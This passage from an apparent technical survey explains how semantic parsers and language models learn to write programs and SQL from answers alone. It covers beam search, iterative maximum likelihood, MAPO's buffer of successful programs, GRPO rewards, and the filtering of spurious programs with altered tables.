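In the Freebase experiments, Liang and colleagues used beam search instead of random sampling. They treated the k most probable programs in the beam as the whole space of programs and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. Guu and colleagues point out that this helps when one program has nearly all the probability, because random sampling would return that program again and again, while a beam still returns k different programs.

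With a small beam, the search discards the good programs early. If none of the five programs in a beam earns a reward, the baseline B is also 0, so R(z) − B is 0 for every program and the update leaves the model unchanged.

A large beam may contain a good program, but it makes training very slow, and the good program still has hardly any probability. Suppose that a beam of 100 contains one good program with a rescaled probability of 0.0001. The baseline is then 0.0001, so the good program gets a weight of 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 0.0001. A typical bad program with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.01 × −0.0001, which is a hundred times smaller in magnitude. A good program with a probability of 0.5 would get a weight of 0.25.

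The search is harder when the correct program is long. Guu and colleagues observe that if an untrained network gives similar probabilities to every token at each step, short programs get probabilities orders of magnitude higher than long ones. A beam therefore fills up with short programs and drops long ones first, even when one of them is correct.

Large language models now run into the same problem when they learn by trial and error. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt against the group's average. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains that the model learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts, so if all of them succeed or all of them fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the gradient is zero.

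In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), 83% of attempts received no reward when a Llama model with 1 billion parameters practised writing code. If failures were independent, all attempts in a group of four would fail 47% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because some problems are harder than others. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the objective to give harder problems more weight. During training, it found at least one correct attempt on a larger share of tasks than GRPO did, but a task with no correct attempt still contributes no gradient.

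These models are pretrained on a great deal of code and mathematics, so they can already solve many problems, and the gradient is zero only on the rest. The Neural Symbolic Machine started with random weights, and its gradient was zero on almost every question.

### How the Neural Symbolic Machine gets started

Liang and colleagues begin with iterative maximum likelihood, which runs in rounds.

1. For each training question, the decoder writes 100 programs by beam search, and the interpreter runs them.
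2. The program with the highest reward in this round or any earlier one becomes the pseudo-gold program. If several programs tie, the shortest wins. Questions for which no program has earned anything sit out the round.
3. The network trains on the pseudo-gold programs for 20 passes through the data, and then the next round begins.

Each round helps the next, since training on better programs improves the network's search. The process usually settles after five to eight rounds. Training is quick because each question has at most one program, which gets a weight of 1 however low its probability under the network. The search takes most of the time, so it is worth making 20 training passes after each one.

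Some programs are too hard to find even with a beam of 100, so Liang and colleagues use a curriculum that starts with an easy version of the task. For the first 10 rounds, programs can use only the Hop function and have at most two expressions. The search then restarts with Hop and Filter and up to three expressions, but Hop can follow only properties that appeared in the best programs from the first stage.

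The question "who plays meg in family guy" shows how this could work. Its full program has a Filter between two Hops. In the first stage, the search can find the version without the filter. Suppose this version returns the two right actors and one from another series. Its precision is 0.67 and its recall is 1, so it has an F1 of 0.8 and becomes the pseudo-gold program. In the second stage, the search already has the two properties it needs and only has to add the filter.

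The curriculum raised the average F1 of the best programs found from 78.5 to 89.5, and the share that returned exactly the right answers from 67.2% to 79.8%. These gains matter for training because the network can't learn from a question when the search misses its program.

Easier examples also help language models get past a zero gradient. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph search task that their starting model never solved. Giving partial credit, rewarding variety and assigning credit more finely all failed to get the model past zero, but adding easier examples to the training set worked without any change to the learning algorithm. *GanitLLM* (2026) reports a similar benefit for mathematics problems in Bengali. On the easier of two tests, plain GRPO eventually caught up with a version that used a curriculum, but on the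 harder one it stagnated.

The final stage of the Neural Symbolic Machine's training is REINFORCE with the pseudo-gold programs added. Only these programs carry over from the first stage, iterative maximum likelihood. The network starts again from random weights, because training that started from the first stage's weights got stuck and gave worse results. The beam now has 5 programs, and their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 0.9. The pseudo-gold program gets the remaining 0.1, whether or not the network would have generated it. If a beam contains a program with a higher reward, that program becomes the new pseudo-gold program.

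Suppose again that all five programs in the beam get a reward of 0. Adding a pseudo-gold program with a reward of 1 raises the baseline to 0.1. The pseudo-gold program gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the five failures together get −0.09. This signal is about 900 times stronger than that from the good program in the beam of 100. The fixed 0.1 biases the gradient, as Liang and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 when they replaced it with a nearly unbiased way of using stored programs.

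REINFORCE is still worth running after iterative maximum likelihood because it also trains the network on complete programs that fail. Iterative maximum likelihood never does this, and Liang and colleagues found that networks trained with it often confused related properties, such as a person's parents, siblings and children. Under REINFORCE, the network samples programs that use the wrong property, and training lowers their probability. REINFORCE also optimizes F1 directly, while iterative maximum likelihood only trains the network to imitate the best program found.

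### Results on WebQuestionsSP

Liang and colleagues held out 620 of the 3,098 training questions to compare the training methods.

| Training method | F1 on training questions | F1 on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 55.1 | 47.8 |
| Iterative maximum likelihood alone | 68.6 | 60.1 |
| REINFORCE with pseudo-gold programs | 83.0 | 67.2 |

REINFORCE alone scored far below the other two. Its F1 was only 55.1 on its own training questions, which shows that it was failing to find good programs rather than overfitting. Its score of 47.8 is still much better than the complete failure on WikiTableQuestions, probably because the search is smaller. Code assistance rules out most properties at each step, and most questions in WebQuestionsSP need only one Hop, so even an untrained network can often find a rewarded program.

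On the test questions, the comparison is with the parser that Yih and colleagues trained both on answers and on programs.

| System | Trained on | F1 | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yih and colleagues' parser | answers | 66.8 | 58.8% |
| Neural Symbolic Machine | answers | 69.0 | 59.5% |
| Yih and colleagues' parser | programs | 71.7 | 63.9% |

The Neural Symbolic Machine closes about half the gap between weak and full supervision on F1, gaining 2.2 of the 4.9 points. On questions answered exactly right, it gains only 0.7 of 5.1 points, or about 11 of 1,639 questions. Liang and colleagues say it closes half the gap, which is about right only for F1. They also didn't train it on the annotated programs, so part of the gain may come from a better network instead of better learning from answers. Still, it matched or beat the earlier parser without any of that parser's hand-made features.

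Longer programs weren't always harder. The F1 was 73.5 for programs with one expression, 59.9 for two and 70.3 for three. Liang and colleagues attribute the high score for three expressions to the narrow range of questions that need them, such as which college someone attended or which countries border Russia. Questions that need two expressions use a wider variety of properties.

### Search failures and ranking failures

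Liang and colleagues divide the errors into two groups. In a search failure, training never finds a program with a high reward. The best programs found had an average F1 of 89.5, so Liang and colleagues estimate that at least 10% of questions fail this way. In a ranking failure, a good program is in the beam but the network ranks another program first. The drop from 89.5 to 67.2 on the held-out questions suggests that about 20% of questions fail this way.

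These estimates are rough because they treat F1 points as if they were questions. By the stricter measure, the best program found returned exactly the right answers for only 79.8% of questions. The search failed on some of the rest because the curriculum never allowed ArgMax or ArgMin, so no beam size would have let it find a correct program for a question about the oldest or the largest of something.

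Ranking failures come mostly from overfitting and from programs that reached the right answer by luck. The network scored 83.0 on questions it had trained on and 67.2 on new ones, despite several measures against overfitting. The most useful measure was starting from word vectors pretrained on a large body of text, without which F1 fell by 5.5 points. Removing the pretrained vectors for property names lowered F1 by 2.7 points, and leaving the names of people and places in the questions lowered it by 2.0. Pretrained vectors had not helped Neural Programmer, perhaps because they are similar for words that call for opposite operations. But the Neural Symbolic Machine has to match the words of a question to one of thousands of property names, many of which appear only once in the training data, so knowing in advance which words have similar meanings helps.

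## How does a store of successful programs help, and do language models still need one?

The pseudo-gold programs gave the Neural Symbolic Machine something to learn from on Freebase, but their weighting was crude. One stored program per question got a weight of 0.1, regardless of the probability the network assigned to it. In 2018 Liang and colleagues replaced this scheme with Memory Augmented Policy Optimization (MAPO), which keeps a memory buffer of successful programs for each question, often many, and uses the network's probabilities to weight each one.

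### Splitting the expected reward

REINFORCE raises the expected reward, J = Σ p(z) R(z), over all programs z. MAPO sorts the programs into those in the buffer and those outside it. Let m be the total probability of the programs in the buffer. Then

J = m × (average reward inside the buffer) + (1 − m) × (average reward outside it)

Each average uses the network's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 within its own group. The gradient splits in the same way:

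∇J = m × (average of R ∇log p inside) + (1 − m) × (average of R ∇log p outside)

This is the same gradient as before, written as two terms. If the buffer is small, training can compute the first term exactly by going through every program in it. It estimates the second term by drawing a program from the network and discarding it if it is already in the buffer.

Suppose three programs answer Q1 ("How many nations won more than 5 silver medals?") correctly. Two are in the buffer, with probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001, and the search hasn't yet found the third, which also has a probability of 0.001. The expected reward is 0.006. A single plain sample estimates it as 1 with a probability of 0.006 and as 0 otherwise. This estimate is correct on average, but it is nearly always 0, and its variance is 0.006 × 0.994 = 0.00596. MAPO adds the 0.005 from the buffer exactly and samples only to estimate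 the third program's contribution. Its estimate still averages 0.006, but the variance is 0.00099, about a sixth as large. The variance of the gradient estimate falls for the same reason.

The method relies on a stored reward staying correct. That holds when an interpreter runs a program, but a robot that repeats the same movements might succeed one day and fail the next.

On WikiTableQuestions the buffers were too large to enumerate, so Liang and colleagues sampled programs separately from inside and outside them. This still lowers the variance of the gradient estimate, just as a pollster gets steadier results by fixing how many people to interview in each region.

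They also dropped the baseline that Williams's rule subtracts from the reward. They calculated that if the buffer holds every successful program, and the gradients vary equally inside and outside it, a baseline multiplies the variance by 2(1 − m)². When m is 0.005, the variance nearly doubles, and a baseline reduces it only when m exceeds about 0.29. Without a baseline, the network learns about failures only indirectly, because raising one program's probability lowers the others.

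### Clipping the buffer's weight

Calculating the stored programs' contribution exactly doesn't solve the cold start. Plain sampling would draw one of the two stored programs about once in 200 tries. MAPO includes both every time, but their weights of 0.004 and 0.001 barely change the network. Liang and colleagues therefore replace m, the stored programs' total probability, with a minimum value α whenever m is smaller than α.

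With α = 0.1, the buffer's weight rises from 0.005 to 0.1, a 20-fold increase. The two stored programs split that weight 80:20, in proportion to their probabilities.

| Program | Probability | Weight without clipping | Weight with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored program A | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Stored program B | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Undiscovered program C | 0.001 | 0.001 on average | 0.0009 on average |

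The table also shows how clipping biases the gradient. B and C have the same probability and reward, so the true gradient weights them equally, but clipping gives B about 22 times the weight of C. Clipping also gives questions that are hard for the network more weight than their expected reward warrants.

The bias fades as training succeeds. Once the combined probability m of A and B exceeds α = 0.1, clipping no longer applies and the gradient is exact again. If sampling finds C, C joins the buffer and gets its proper weight in the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that the share of questions on which clipping was active approached zero towards the end of training.

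Setting α to 0 gives plain expected reward, and setting it to 1 gives marginal likelihood over the stored programs. On a question the network is bad at, MAPO updates the stored programs exactly as marginal likelihood would, but a tenth as strongly. On a question it has mostly learned, MAPO acts like REINFORCE. The version of iterative maximum likelihood that averages over all successful programs would give A and B equal weight, which is worse if B is right only by luck.

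### Filling the buffer without repeating programs

The buffer can hold only programs that the search finds, and random sampling wastes many of its draws on repeats. If an untrained network gives some short program a probability of 0.01, a search that draws 50,000 programs will draw that one about 500 times, and the runs after the first add no information.

Systematic exploration avoids this by recording every finished program and every partial program whose possible endings have all been tried. Before the decoder picks a token, the search removes each option that would produce a recorded program, whether finished or partial. For example, after "(argmax all_rows" on the medal table, the decoder can choose Rank, Gold or Silver. Once the search has tried every program that begins by taking the argmax of Rank, it removes Rank from those options. If no options remain, the search records the partial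 program too.

The record is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can hold billions of sequences in a few gigabytes. It occasionally marks a new sequence as already seen, so the search may skip a few programs.

Before training, Liang and colleagues used a random network to generate 50,000 programs this way for each WikiTableQuestions question. The search then continued during training with the current network.

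Handwritten rules also helped the random search. It could use count only if the question contained "how", "many", "total" or "number", and mode only if it contained "most". The greater-than filter needed a comparative or one of a few words such as "more" or "above", so the search could not have used it for a question about nations that won "over 5" silvers. These rules applied only to the random search, and the network could later find such programs by itself. Liang and colleagues present MAPO as needing no manual feature engineering, but a list of trigger words modelled on an earlier parser's grammar is fairly close to feature engineering.

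### Results on Wikipedia tables

Liang and colleagues compared the training methods on the same network. They also used WikiSQL, a dataset of 80,654 questions about 24,241 Wikipedia tables, where each question has an SQL query. Its questions are simpler than those in WikiTableQuestions because the queries only select a column, apply conditions and sometimes compute a total or a count. Liang and colleagues ignored the queries and trained on the answers.

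| Training method | WikiTableQuestions, development | WikiSQL, development |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | below 10% | below 10% |
| Iterative maximum likelihood | 36.8% | 70.1% |
| Most probable stored program only | 39.3% | 70.2% |
| Marginal likelihood | 39.7% | 70.7% |
| MAPO | 42.3% | 72.2% |
| MAPO without systematic exploration | below 10% | below 10% |
| MAPO without clipping | below 10% | below 10% |

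The figures for the methods that learned are averages over five runs, which differed by only a few tenths of a point. MAPO's lead of 2.6 points over marginal likelihood, or about 74 questions, is therefore real but small. A store of successful programs matters far more, since every method that trains on one gets above 36%, except MAPO without clipping. That version had the same store but failed because the exact expected-reward gradient gave the stored programs too little weight for the network to start learning.

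On the WikiTableQuestions test set, the best single MAPO network got 43.8% and an ensemble of ten got 46.3%. Neural Programmer got 34.2% and 37.7%, although part of the gap probably comes from the Neural Symbolic Machine's larger set of functions. The best earlier result was 43.7%, from a grammar-based parser published in 2017, so a single MAPO network only matched it, while the ensemble beat it. Another 2017 system had reached 45.9% using training programs that people had helped to filter.

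On WikiSQL's test set, a single MAPO network got 72.6% and the ensemble 74.9%. Seven systems trained on the annotated queries ranged from 59.4% to 78.5%. The ensemble beat six of them, and the single network beat four. This is strong evidence for weak supervision, but WikiSQL suits it unusually well. The answers come from annotated queries, and MAPO's functions cover the operations in those queries, so nearly every question should have a correct program that MAPO can write. About a fifth of the questions in WikiTableQuestions have no such program.

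Training also took much less computing than it had on Freebase, which needed 50 database servers. With two graphics cards and 30 processors searching for programs, a run took about three hours on WikiTableQuestions and seven on WikiSQL.

### Rewarding language models for correct queries

MAPO's networks had to learn what every function was for, whereas a large language model can already write SQL. *SQL-R1* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and *Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) all trained models from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family for programming, by running their queries and rewarding correct results. All three used GRPO, which scores each attempt against others at the same question.

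For each question the model writes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets the weight

(reward − group average) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Yao and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a query that returns the right result, 0.1 for one that runs but returns something else, and 0 for one that fails to run. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right, 10 run with the wrong result and 2 fail. The average reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation 0.40. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for a right result, −0.53 for a wrong one and −0.78 for a failure. To keep the update small, the method also caps how much an attempt can gain from a change in its probability and penalises drifting away from the starting model.

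GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly serves the same purpose as MAPO's clipping, because it gives rare successes more weight. With rewards of 1 and 0, a lone success among 16 attempts gets a weight of +3.87, while each of 15 successes among 16 gets only +0.26. But GRPO can give weight only to successes it has sampled. If the model writes a program once in 200 tries, a group of 16 contains it about 8% of the time, whereas MAPO would have it in the buffer.

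The reward in Ma and colleagues' system has four parts. A query earns 1 point for the correct format, 2 for running without an error and 3 for returning the right result, with penalties of the same size for failing. Only correct answers can earn the fourth part, which depends on length. A well-formatted query therefore scores at least 6 if it is right, 0 if it runs but is wrong, and −1 if it doesn't run.

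Pourreza and colleagues add partial credit for resembling the annotated query. Their reward counts the tables, columns and pairs of neighbouring tokens that the generated query shares with it, and a second language model grades incorrect queries. This needs the correct program, so it is no longer weak supervision. The other two systems compare only results, although the reference results come from annotated queries. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) states the assumption behind comparing only results: "if the answer is correct, so is the code". That is often false, as the medal table showed.

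All three report answer accuracy on the development set of BIRD, which has 1,534 questions about large, untidy databases. The results are for the model with 7 billion parameters, without prior supervised training on SQL.

| System | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Yao and colleagues | 50.9% | 63.9% |
| Pourreza and colleagues | 58.7% | 64.0% |

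The same model starts at three different scores because the set-ups differ. Ma and colleagues take a vote among eight queries, and Pourreza and colleagues first use another model to cut the database description down to the relevant parts. The gains of 4.9, 13.0 and 5.3 points therefore don't show how the three rewards rank, but the final scores are very close.

### Does partial credit help?

If only correct results earn a reward, a query with one wrong column scores zero, the same as one that is entirely wrong. Pourreza and colleagues tested partial credit and found that it raised accuracy from 62.3% to 64.0%, or about 26 questions. *Think2SQL*, a study of the newer Qwen3 models, also found that a more detailed reward beat a yes-or-no one, and that the effect depended on model size. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes rewards based on the share of matching columns and cells, which is similar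 to the F1 reward that the Neural Symbolic Machine used on Freebase.

Yao and colleagues came to the opposite view, finding that finer rewards made their models "lazy": training settled for easy partial points. Their simple reward also got 66.5% with a 14-billion-parameter model, against 64.2% for Pourreza and colleagues' version. But the two teams filtered their training data differently, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a test that changes only the reward. Partial credit probably helps a little, but it requires an annotated query for every question.

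Ma and colleagues tested the four parts of their reward by removing each in turn. Removing the reward for a correct result lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, the smallest drop of the four, while removing the format reward lowered it by 2.7. The small drop doesn't mean that correctness hardly matters, because the model could still earn the length reward, which goes only to correct answers.

### Does pretraining remove the cold start?

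For most questions, a language model can find a successful program by sampling, without a store. A model that answers over half the questions correctly before training earns rewards from the first step, while REINFORCE on an untrained network never got above 10%. Even when a model solves a question only one time in ten, 16 attempts include at least one success 81% of the time. None of the three results above needed a supervised warm-up, in which the model first trains on questions paired with correct queries.

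Ma et al. and Yao et al. also tested such a warm-up. The 2.5 million examples in the table are synthetic, and another team had published OmniSQL, the model trained on them.

| Source | Model size | Warm-up examples | BIRD before reinforcement learning | BIRD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 7 billion | none | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | 7 billion | 200,000 | 57.0% | 59.2% |
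| Ma and colleagues | 7 billion | 2.5 million | 66.1% | 66.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | 14 billion | none | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | 14 billion | 2.5 million | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | 7 billion | none | 50.9% | 63.9% |
| Yao and colleagues | 7 billion | 2.5 million | 63.9% | 67.6% |

The smaller warm-up left the model 3.9 points below the one that had none. The larger one helped the 7-billion-parameter model by about 3.5 points in both studies, though in Ma and colleagues' study nearly all of the gain came from the warm-up itself, and reinforcement learning added only half a point. It made no useful difference for the 14-billion-parameter model. These results fit Ma and colleagues' conclusion that a warm-up is "not universally essential". A warm-up gives a better starting model, and a bad start is hard to undo. When Yao and colleagues began with QwQ-32B, a model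 trained for mathematics and general reasoning, they ended at 55.2%, compared with 64.9% for a programming model of the same size.

Supervised training can also make a model less accurate on databases and questions unlike those it was trained on. When Pourreza and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on BIRD's annotated queries, its accuracy on Spider, a different dataset, fell from 77.9% to 68.1%. Reinforcement learning on BIRD instead raised it slightly, from 77.9% to 78.7%.

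### The questions that still give no signal

A benchmark average doesn't show which questions a model never gets right. When every attempt at such a question gets the same score, GRPO still gets no training signal from it.

The usual response is to drop such questions. *ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) draws 12 times as many questions as each training step needs and keeps only those with both right and wrong results. Yao and colleagues filtered their extra synthetic questions in advance, keeping only those that their best model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. Adding the filtered questions raised their 14-billion-parameter model's score on BIRD from 64.9% to 66.5%, while adding the unfiltered set lowered it slightly to 64.6%. Some of the rejected questions surely had wrong annotations, but others were probably just hard, and the filter doesn't distinguish between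 the two.

A warm-up can bring some of these questions back. Kakkar and colleagues train Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, and let it run queries, inspect columns and search for stored values before it gives its final answer. Unlike the Neural Symbolic Machine's decoder, the model therefore sees intermediate results while it is still writing. Training ignores the text the database returns, since the model didn't generate it.

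This system reached 73.66% on BIRD with reinforcement learning alone and 74.32% when a supervised stage came first, a gain of about 10 questions. Kakkar and colleagues found that the supervised stage increased the share of hard questions with at least one success in 16 attempts, and that reinforcement learning then made those successes more reliable. The supervised stage therefore addressed the search failure seen in the Neural Symbolic Machine, and reinforcement learning addressed the ranking failure.

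Training on examples before reinforcement learning seems to matter more for small models and for systems with several parts. *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026) first trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples, to make its exploration during reinforcement learning more stable. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trains one model to choose the relevant columns and then write the query. The model gets a reward only if it does both well, so it first trains on examples it generated itself.

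A strong enough model may not need a store of successful programs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, trained Kimi-K2.6, one of the best open models, on about 2,500 questions from BIRD that experts had checked and corrected. The recipe that Thinking Machines, an AI company, published for this model in 2026 includes neither a warm-up nor a store of past successes. On a corrected set of BIRD questions, the model scored 91.4% with one attempt and 92.97% with a vote among 16 attempts, compared with an estimated 92.96% for people.

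For a model like this, wrong labels are a bigger obstacle than missing rewards. Experts found errors in 52.1% of the annotated queries they checked, and each error can cause training to reward a wrong query or penalise a right one. When Zhu and colleagues trained another large model, Qwen3-235B, on the corrected questions rather than the originals, its accuracy rose by 12 to 16 points on three tests, several times the gain from any of the warm-ups above.

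### Where the store of successes went

Researchers still keep successful programs, mostly as supervised training data. *ACE-SQL* builds its warm-up set by sampling queries from the model itself and keeping those whose results match the annotated query's. *Integrating Reasoning and Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Self-Enhanced Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeats a similar cycle for several rounds. In each round, the model writes out its reasoning and a query, a check filters out unsuccessful attempts, and the next model trains on the rest. This is essentially the iterative maximum likelihood that Liang and colleagues used on Freebase, with a far better starting model.

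Training on a store of successful programs can match reinforcement learning with a simple reward. Pourreza and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by Gemini, a larger model, keeping only reasoning that led to correct queries. The model scored 62.8%, compared with 62.3% for reinforcement learning on execution results alone, a gap of about eight questions.

Replaying old successes during reinforcement learning is rarer. The SQL systems above train on new attempts, and the clearest examples of replay come from work on reasoning more generally. *RLEP* (2025) adds stored correct solutions to each group of new attempts and computes the average and standard deviation of the rewards over the whole mixture. Even if every new attempt fails, the group contains some successes and so produces a gradient, as a beam of five failures did when the pseudo-gold program was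 added.

Replay is harder with a language model because each update changes the model so much that its old attempts soon stop resembling what it would write now. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, therefore discard stored attempts once they reach a certain age and always mix the rest with new ones. They replay the attempts with the largest weights first, which can include bad failures as well as successes. Their method beat both plain GRPO and simple replay on five mathematics benchmarks and three model sizes.

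MAPO did not need to discard anything, probably in large part because its sequences were short. A table program has perhaps 13 tokens that the network really chooses. At a probability of 0.9 each, the whole program has a probability of 0.25, well above a clipping threshold of 0.1. A language model may write 500 tokens of reasoning before its query, and even at 0.99 each, that exact text has a probability of less than 0.007. Clipping would therefore stay active on nearly every question throughout training, and its bias would never fade. The model would also learn to reproduce one particular wording out of many equally good ones. Storing only the final query would avoid this, but the model would lose the reasoning that led to it.

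*MEM-SQL* (2026) uses a store when the model answers a question instead of when it trains. It collects past questions about a database with their verified queries, and breaks the queries into reusable pieces, such as a particular way of joining two tables. For a new question, it retrieves the matching pieces and gives them to the language model. The model's weights don't change, so there is no policy gradient, and the store also stayed fixed in the tests.

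## What happens when a program gets the right answer for the wrong reason?

Q3 asks which nation won the most silver medals, and the answer is USA. At least four short programs return that answer on the medal table. The last column shows what each would return if GBR had won 13 silvers instead of 4.

| Program | Medal table | GBR with 13 silvers |
|---|---|---|
| argmax(Silver), read Nation | USA | GBR |
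| argmax(Gold), read Nation | USA | USA |
| argmin(Rank), read Nation | USA | USA |
| first row, read Nation | USA | USA |

Only the argmax of Silver expresses the question. The other three are spurious programs, which return the right answer on the given table but don't express what the question asks. Training on answers gives all four the same reward, so a network can learn that "most silver" means the lowest rank. Neural Programmer and the Neural Symbolic Machine both face this problem.

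Real questions have many more such programs. With a flexible program language, *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* found an average of about 25,000 programs that return the known answer to each WikiTableQuestions question.

### Why training favors the wrong programs

Guu and colleagues studied the problem on SCONE, a dataset of instructions rather than questions about tables. Each example has a starting arrangement of objects, five instructions and the resulting arrangement. In the Scene domain, the objects are people in colored hats and shirts. For an instruction to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue, one spurious program moves whoever is wearing a red shirt to position 1. It gives the right result because the man is also wearing a red shirt and position 1 happens to be the right place. A network trained on this program learns that "yellow hat" means red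 shirt.

On average, at least 1,600 programs per example produce the right final arrangement, and almost all of them are spurious. A program can pick out the same person by hat, shirt or position, so the number of possible programs multiplies over several instructions.

The search finds spurious programs early because they are numerous and many are short, which makes them more probable under an untrained network. In Guu and colleagues' illustration, a short spurious program is about 100 times as probable as the longer correct one. Training then raises the probability of the programs the search has found, so the search is more likely to find them again, while the correct program may never enter the beam.

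A perfect search wouldn't solve this. Suppose the search finds both programs, the spurious one with a probability of 0.01 and the correct one with 0.0001. Marginal likelihood divides the update in proportion to these probabilities:

- spurious program: 0.01 ÷ 0.0101 = 99%
- correct program: 0.0001 ÷ 0.0101 = 1%

The two programs earn the same reward, but the spurious one gets at least 99 times the weight. If a training step of size 1 acted directly on the programs' scores, the spurious program would go from 100 times as probable as the correct one to about 264 times as probable. REINFORCE divides its update between the two programs in the same proportions.

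Guu and colleagues use a "meritocratic" update, which raises each program's share to a power β between 0 and 1, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

| β | Spurious program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (marginal likelihood) | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 24% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Even with β at 0, this one example hardly helps the correct program catch up, since both scores rise by almost the same amount. The help comes from other examples. Every instruction that mentions a yellow hat has a correct program that looks for one, so the updates favoring those programs add up. The spurious programs for the same instructions follow no consistent pattern, so their updates tend to cancel. If the correct programs got only 1% of the weight, their updates would add up to little.

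Guu and colleagues search for programs with randomised beam search. It fills each place in the beam with a random choice from the remaining options with probability ε, and otherwise with the most probable one. With a beam of 32 and ε at 0.15, it fills about five places at random, so an improbable program has some chance of surviving to the end.

The table shows how often the final arrangement was right after all five instructions, as the median of five training runs. Alchemy and Tangrams are the other two domains.

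| Search | Update | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 32 | β = 1 | 23.2% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Beam of 128 | β = 1 | 46.4% | 28.6% | 13.9% |
| Randomised beam of 32 | β = 1 | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| Randomised beam of 32 | β = 0 | 46.3% | 23.5% | 42.4% |

Randomising the search helped in all three domains, and it helped more than using a beam four times as large. The equal update gained 9 points on Scene but lost 11 on Tangrams, and no single value of β was best in every domain. Guu and colleagues suggest starting with a low β, while the network's preferences are still unreliable, and raising it as training goes on.

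With settings chosen separately for each domain, the full method reached 52.9% on Alchemy, 37.1% on Tangrams and 46.2% on Scene. Ordinary beam search with marginal likelihood got 47.3%, 32.2% and 32.5%. But REINFORCE did just as well on Tangrams, at 37.3%. Programs in that domain can refer to an object only by its position, so there are fewer ways for a wrong program to get the right answer by accident.

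In one training example, the instruction tells a man in a purple shirt and red hat to move next to another man, described by his own shirt and hat. The network trained with ordinary beam search gave a probability of 0.887 to a program that moves the second person in the row to position 2. The network trained with the new method spread its probability over several rewarded programs, and the most probable of them, at 0.122, was correct. The first network had the higher expected reward on this example, which is the measure that training uses, but at test time it referred to people only by position and never by their clothes.

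### Altering the table

A spurious program will give a wrong answer on some altered versions of the table. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang use this to filter the programs found for each question.

1. They collect every program, up to a size limit, that returns the known answer. Beam search would miss many of these, so they group partial programs by what they return. On the medal table, argmax(Silver), argmax(Gold) and "first row" all return the USA's row, so the search extends them as if they were one and lists them separately at the end.
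2. They make 30 altered copies of the table by redrawing each column's cells from the values already in that column. Sorted columns stay sorted, and anything the question names has to appear in the copy.
3. They run every program on every copy and group the programs that agree on all 30. This gives an average of 1,237 groups per question.
4. They pick five copies, pay crowd workers to answer the question on each, and keep only the groups that match the workers' answers.

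An altered medal table might look like this.

| Nation | Rank | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHN | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| USA | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| RUS | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| GBR | 4 | 2 | 11 |

For Q3, the correct program now returns RUS and the three spurious ones return CHN, so a single worker who answers "RUS" rules out all three.

Some copies separate the programs better than others. Suppose four groups of programs remain. If the groups give four different answers on a copy, one answer from a worker settles the matter. If three of them agree, a worker's answer may leave three still in play. Pasupat and Liang score a choice of copies by the uncertainty it would leave,

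(1/N) Σ n log n,

where N is the number of groups and each n counts the groups that give the same answers as one another. For the copy with four different answers the score is 0. When the four groups split two and two it is 0.69, and when they split three and one it is 0.82. The five copies with the lowest score go to the workers.

With ideal answers, calculated from a hand-written correct program, five altered copies removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. Real workers' answers ruled out the correct group on 9% of 177 questions, because of mistakes, altered data that made no sense (such as a person who died before being born) or a different reading of the question. On the other questions, the filter removed 92.1% of the spurious programs. With around 25,000 candidates to begin with, that could easily leave more than a thousand spurious programs.

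Keeping sorted columns sorted can also let a wrong program through. The medal table lists nations in order of golds, and if a descending column counts as sorted, every copy will too. For "Which nation won the most gold medals?", the program that picks the first row would then agree with the correct one on nearly all 30 copies, and no worker's answer could rule it out.

### What the filter was worth

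Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner published a neural parser in 2017 that scored 43.3% on WikiTableQuestions with one network and 45.9% with five. They credited the design of the network. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues expected the trained parser to write spurious programs, but *It was the training data pruning too!* (2018) reports that it mostly didn't. Pasupat told them the reason was that the public file of training programs had already been through the altered-table filter. Krishnamurthy's team may have used the file without noticing this.

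When Mudrakarta and colleagues trained the same parser on the unfiltered programs, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The previous best single network, from Haug and colleagues, scored 34.8%, so the filter accounted for about 7 of the new parser's 8.5 points of improvement. Retuning the parser for the unfiltered data might have recovered a little of the loss, and Mudrakarta and colleagues stress that the parser's design mattered too. Still, few changes in network design have moved scores on this dataset by 7 points.

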